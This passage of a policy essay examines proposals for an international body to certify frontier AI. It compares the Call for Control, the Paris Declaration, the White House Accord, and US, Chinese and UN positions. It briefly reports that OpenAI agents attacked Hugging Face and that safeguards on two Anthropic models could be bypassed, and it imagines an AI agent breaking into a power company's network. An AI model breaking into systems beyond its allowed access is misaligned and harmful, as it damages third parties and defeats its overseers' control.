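Events in June 2026 strengthened this suspicion. Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. TechCentral observes that Hassabis's standards body would make such decisions more predictable but leave the government's export-control powers intact. It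 adds that no African government would have a say in the body that decided which models reached African users.

A common argument for giving powerful states a larger role is that they will not join a body they cannot influence. Trager and colleagues list weighted voting, permanent seats and decisions by consensus as ways to do this. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAIO could do the same for AI, with the seats changing hands as other countries caught up. This arrangement seems reasonable for writing standards, but it would be much harder to defend when the board ruled on an American or Chinese case, unless it adopted ICAO's rule that the parties to a dispute may not vote.

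Large companies might also capture a certifier. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process, and that smaller rivals do not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should protect most start-ups. But a start-up whose models reached the frontier would face the full set of rules just as it began to threaten the leading companies.

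### Slowness against the pace of AI

Belfield expects that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build. Trager and colleagues hoped in 2023 that governments could agree on the structure of an IAIO within six months of a summit, but several AI summits have since passed without producing an IAIO.

A certifier would also have to keep its standards current. Trager and colleagues propose that a private or partly private body revise them regularly and that national regulators make urgent decisions. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months and dropping those that models have mastered. But if the tests changed that often, the same model might pass in March and fail in June, and the certifier would find it harder to tell whether each generation of models was better aligned than the last.

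Certifying AI systems quickly would not by itself make them safer. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A quick certificate could also increase risk if a developer took it as permission to rush deployment.

Any design needs a rule for what happens when the certifier is late in reviewing a training run. If training may begin unless the certifier objects in time, as in one of the MIRI drafts, an understaffed certifier would let dangerous runs through. If training must wait for approval, as in the last stage of Belfield's national rules, every week of delay would cost the developer money, and the developer and its government would press the certifier to decide before it was ready.

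## What governments have accepted and refused

All of these designs would require governments to give an international body some power they now hold themselves. Governments have discussed this since 2023, mostly in non-binding declarations. These declarations are good evidence of the wording their signatories could agree on, and comparing drafts and texts can show which ideas they dropped. They are much weaker evidence of what a government would do if a certifier ruled against one of its own companies, because a leader can endorse "verification" without having to let inspectors in.

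In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. A month later, the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. At the meeting, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the IAEA and ICAO among the possible models.

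The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI was more cautious than he was. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not recommend an AI agency. The members thought governments might later need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. For now, they proposed smaller steps, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in 2025.

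### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland revived the idea of an institution on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) make three requests:

1. Companies should test models before deployment and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
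2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request matters most for certification, but it is weakly worded. "Enable verification" could mean anything from publishing a common test to sending inspectors. The text does not mention licensing or any power to block a model. If a developer trained a model that could break into most banks, the institution could call governments to a meeting, but the developer could continue training in the meantime. The leaders also don't say who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. Because the thresholds concern capability, the institution might never have to judge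 whether a model is aligned.

The leaders call testing "mandatory" but address the request to companies, which cannot impose it on their competitors. A government would have to pass a law requiring it, and every leader who signed could propose one at home without waiting for the UN.

Twenty-two leaders signed, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. They represented 20 countries (some reports counted 21) and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch (Hindustan Times, 2026).

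Most of these governments host no frontier developer, so they have little of the power over such companies that they were offering to share. They do control access to their own markets, and together with the Commission they could use it to put pressure on an American developer that refused outside testing. But the Call contains no threat to restrict sales.

### The Paris Declaration

France and Britain did sign the next text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. So did Japan, Sierra Leone and five countries whose leaders had backed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China again did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI.

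The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". The full text published by the Government of the Netherlands specifies standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. The promise sounds stronger than anything in the Call, but it lets national authorities decide which standards count. A national authority could recognize an international body's standard, much as states write ICAO's standards into their own law, or it could recognize only its own.

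The proposed institution has also been dropped. The signatories mention the Call for Control approvingly, but the closest they come to creating a new body is a promise to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. It's hard to know who wanted this change, since both the companies and the newly added governments had to accept the wording. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

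The Paris text is in one respect better suited than the Call to certification before scaling. The Call asks for testing before deployment, whereas the Paris commitments cover a model's whole life and list misalignment and loss of control among the risks. Developers also promise to have a way to shut a model down during training and internal use, which would apply to internal prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face attack. The declaration does not specify who could order a company to shut a model down.

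The text sets no timetable or penalties either. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against it but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Britain's signature may be a modest sign of progress. Britain refused to sign the statement from an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, partly because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance", according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. But the 2025 statement covered much broader subjects, including jobs and the environment, so Britain may not have changed its position. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, now plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

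The Children First Declaration, a separate text that dozens of countries signed at the Paris Peace Forum, may go further. President Emmanuel Macron said the signatories had agreed that no AI system should reach children without testing, assessment and authorization (UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*). Requiring authorization is a form of licensing, so if Macron's summary is accurate, governments are more willing to accept licensing in principle when it covers a group that everyone wants to protect. The signatories gave themselves until 2045 to achieve concrete results.

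### American refusals and the White House Accord

The United States has rejected international control of AI several times. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralized control by international bodies (the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He used the same phrase in India in February 2026 (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). At the Security Council in September 2026 he argued that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

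The United States opposed even the UN's scientific panel, which only studies AI. In February 2026 the American delegate demanded a recorded vote on appointing its 40 members and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that Lauren Lovelace of the American mission said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

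Kratsios does accept regulation by national governments. He told the Council that Americans' elected representatives would legislate for them and that other countries should do the same for their own people. The United States also lets ICAO audit its aviation regulator, so it does not object in general to foreigners checking how it supervises a dangerous industry. But the United States was the leading air power when it helped write ICAO's rules. Aviation safety also gives no country a decisive advantage over its rivals, whereas President Trump describes AI as a winner-take-all race.

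At home, the administration has preferred promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the president's new name for AI. The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The government does not appoint the auditors, and the Accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

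On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies (CNA, 2026). By the end of the month they are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will monitor the alignment of their models, so that the models do not get into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, they are to have minimum standards for these controls, which the auditors would presumably want to apply. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

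This is the only one of the three main texts with deadlines for checking anything to do with alignment. It involves no international body at all:

| Text | Who writes the standard | Who gets access | Who decides whether the standard is met | Who enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Governments together, perhaps with a new institution | Qualified evaluators, if companies agree | Not stated | Not stated |
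| Paris Declaration | National authorities set or recognize it | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" | National authorities, with help from evaluators | National authorities, where their law allows |
| White House Accord | The companies, which also meet to share good practice | An auditor or evaluator that the company works with | The auditor reports to the company's board committee | The company |

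Only the Call's signatories consider giving an international institution any part of these powers, and they limit its role to standards and some unspecified help with verification.

### The order that withdrew two models

The US government already has some power to block access to a model, as its June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed. The directive followed a report that the safeguards of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could be bypassed. It applied only to foreign users but led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone for 18 days.

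The restriction did not require anyone to certify that the models were dangerous. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it.

The directive is better evidence about government power than the declarations are, because a company obeyed it. It is a limited precedent, because officials restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training another. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but only in the EU.

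American officials have not been very open about their requirements. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies to clear up confusion about the rules, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government is not making them public. A foreign certifier would struggle to recognize or criticize American rules it cannot read. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report is due around the start of February 2027 and may settle whether any of this becomes law.

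### China's position and the Shanghai organization

China speaks much more favourably about international governance. It does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that he also accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

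China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 (Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026)). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it with its headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia and ten African states (Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026)). Kazakhstan signed both this agreement and the Call for Control.

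Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, but states normally have to ratify such a treaty before it takes effect. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives no date for that. The aims it reports are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". They do not include inspecting companies or approving models.

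President Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai the next day suggests that the organization will mainly help developing countries catch up. He offered them 5,000 training and seminar places. He wanted AI to stay under human control but objected to stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The objection fits Beijing's complaints about American export controls on chips.

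China risks fairly little by supporting UN oversight as long as the United States refuses it. If the United States accepted it, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to let foreign evaluators examine DeepSeek's unreleased models. Neither Xi's offer nor the organization's stated aims commit them to allow this.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to much less than a certifier. After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

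In November Trump and Xi met again in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. On the same trip Trump repeated that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not an attack. But Beijing would have to take the caller's word for it, because neither side has offered the other a way to check. Regular talks might eventually create enough trust for limited inspections, as they did in nuclear arms control, though that took decades.

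### The scientists and the UN

The UN panel that Washington opposed is now at work. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity and assess existing research in an annual report. The panel has no power to test models or demand records from companies. In September it published a brief on AI agents that described the Hugging Face attack. One of its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Security Council the same week and called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

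Even a panel that only summarizes published research has faced disputes about independence. Ukraine abstained on the appointments because it believed that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a large bank. Governments are likely to argue harder over who may read a company's training logs.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were among roughly 400 scientists from 34 countries who called for international containment standards in a letter of 13 October. The body they propose would also keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. They say developers should adopt strict containment at once, and according to Report, they consider voluntary commitments inadequate. Their request is more specific than the Call for Control, but the scientists cannot give the body any powers, and their letter is evidence of expert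 opinion rather than of what states will accept.

UN members have split over a milder proposal. In late November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the policy dialogue. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), China, India and Brazil voted for the resolution, while the United States and the EU objected. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

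The EU had supported the panel in February, so it was not opposing the panel itself. The Russian draft also calls for giving developing countries wider access to AI and warns against a few companies and states monopolizing it. CNews reports that Western governments particularly resisted the provisions on sharing technology. A certifier that needed votes from both camps would face the same bargaining over access, because many poorer countries want access to AI at least as much as they want it inspected.

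Singapore has made the most ambitious proposal from a government so far. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. Under a framework convention, states usually accept general duties first and negotiate the difficult details later, so early signatures would not be evidence of whether states would comply with inspections. Balakrishnan said the main obstacle is distrust between countries, and he wants to begin with comparable tests and incident reports.

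The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December, to build support before the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Delegates cannot adopt a treaty at an informal meeting, but Singapore and its supporters can find out how many governments would join negotiations if the United States stayed away.
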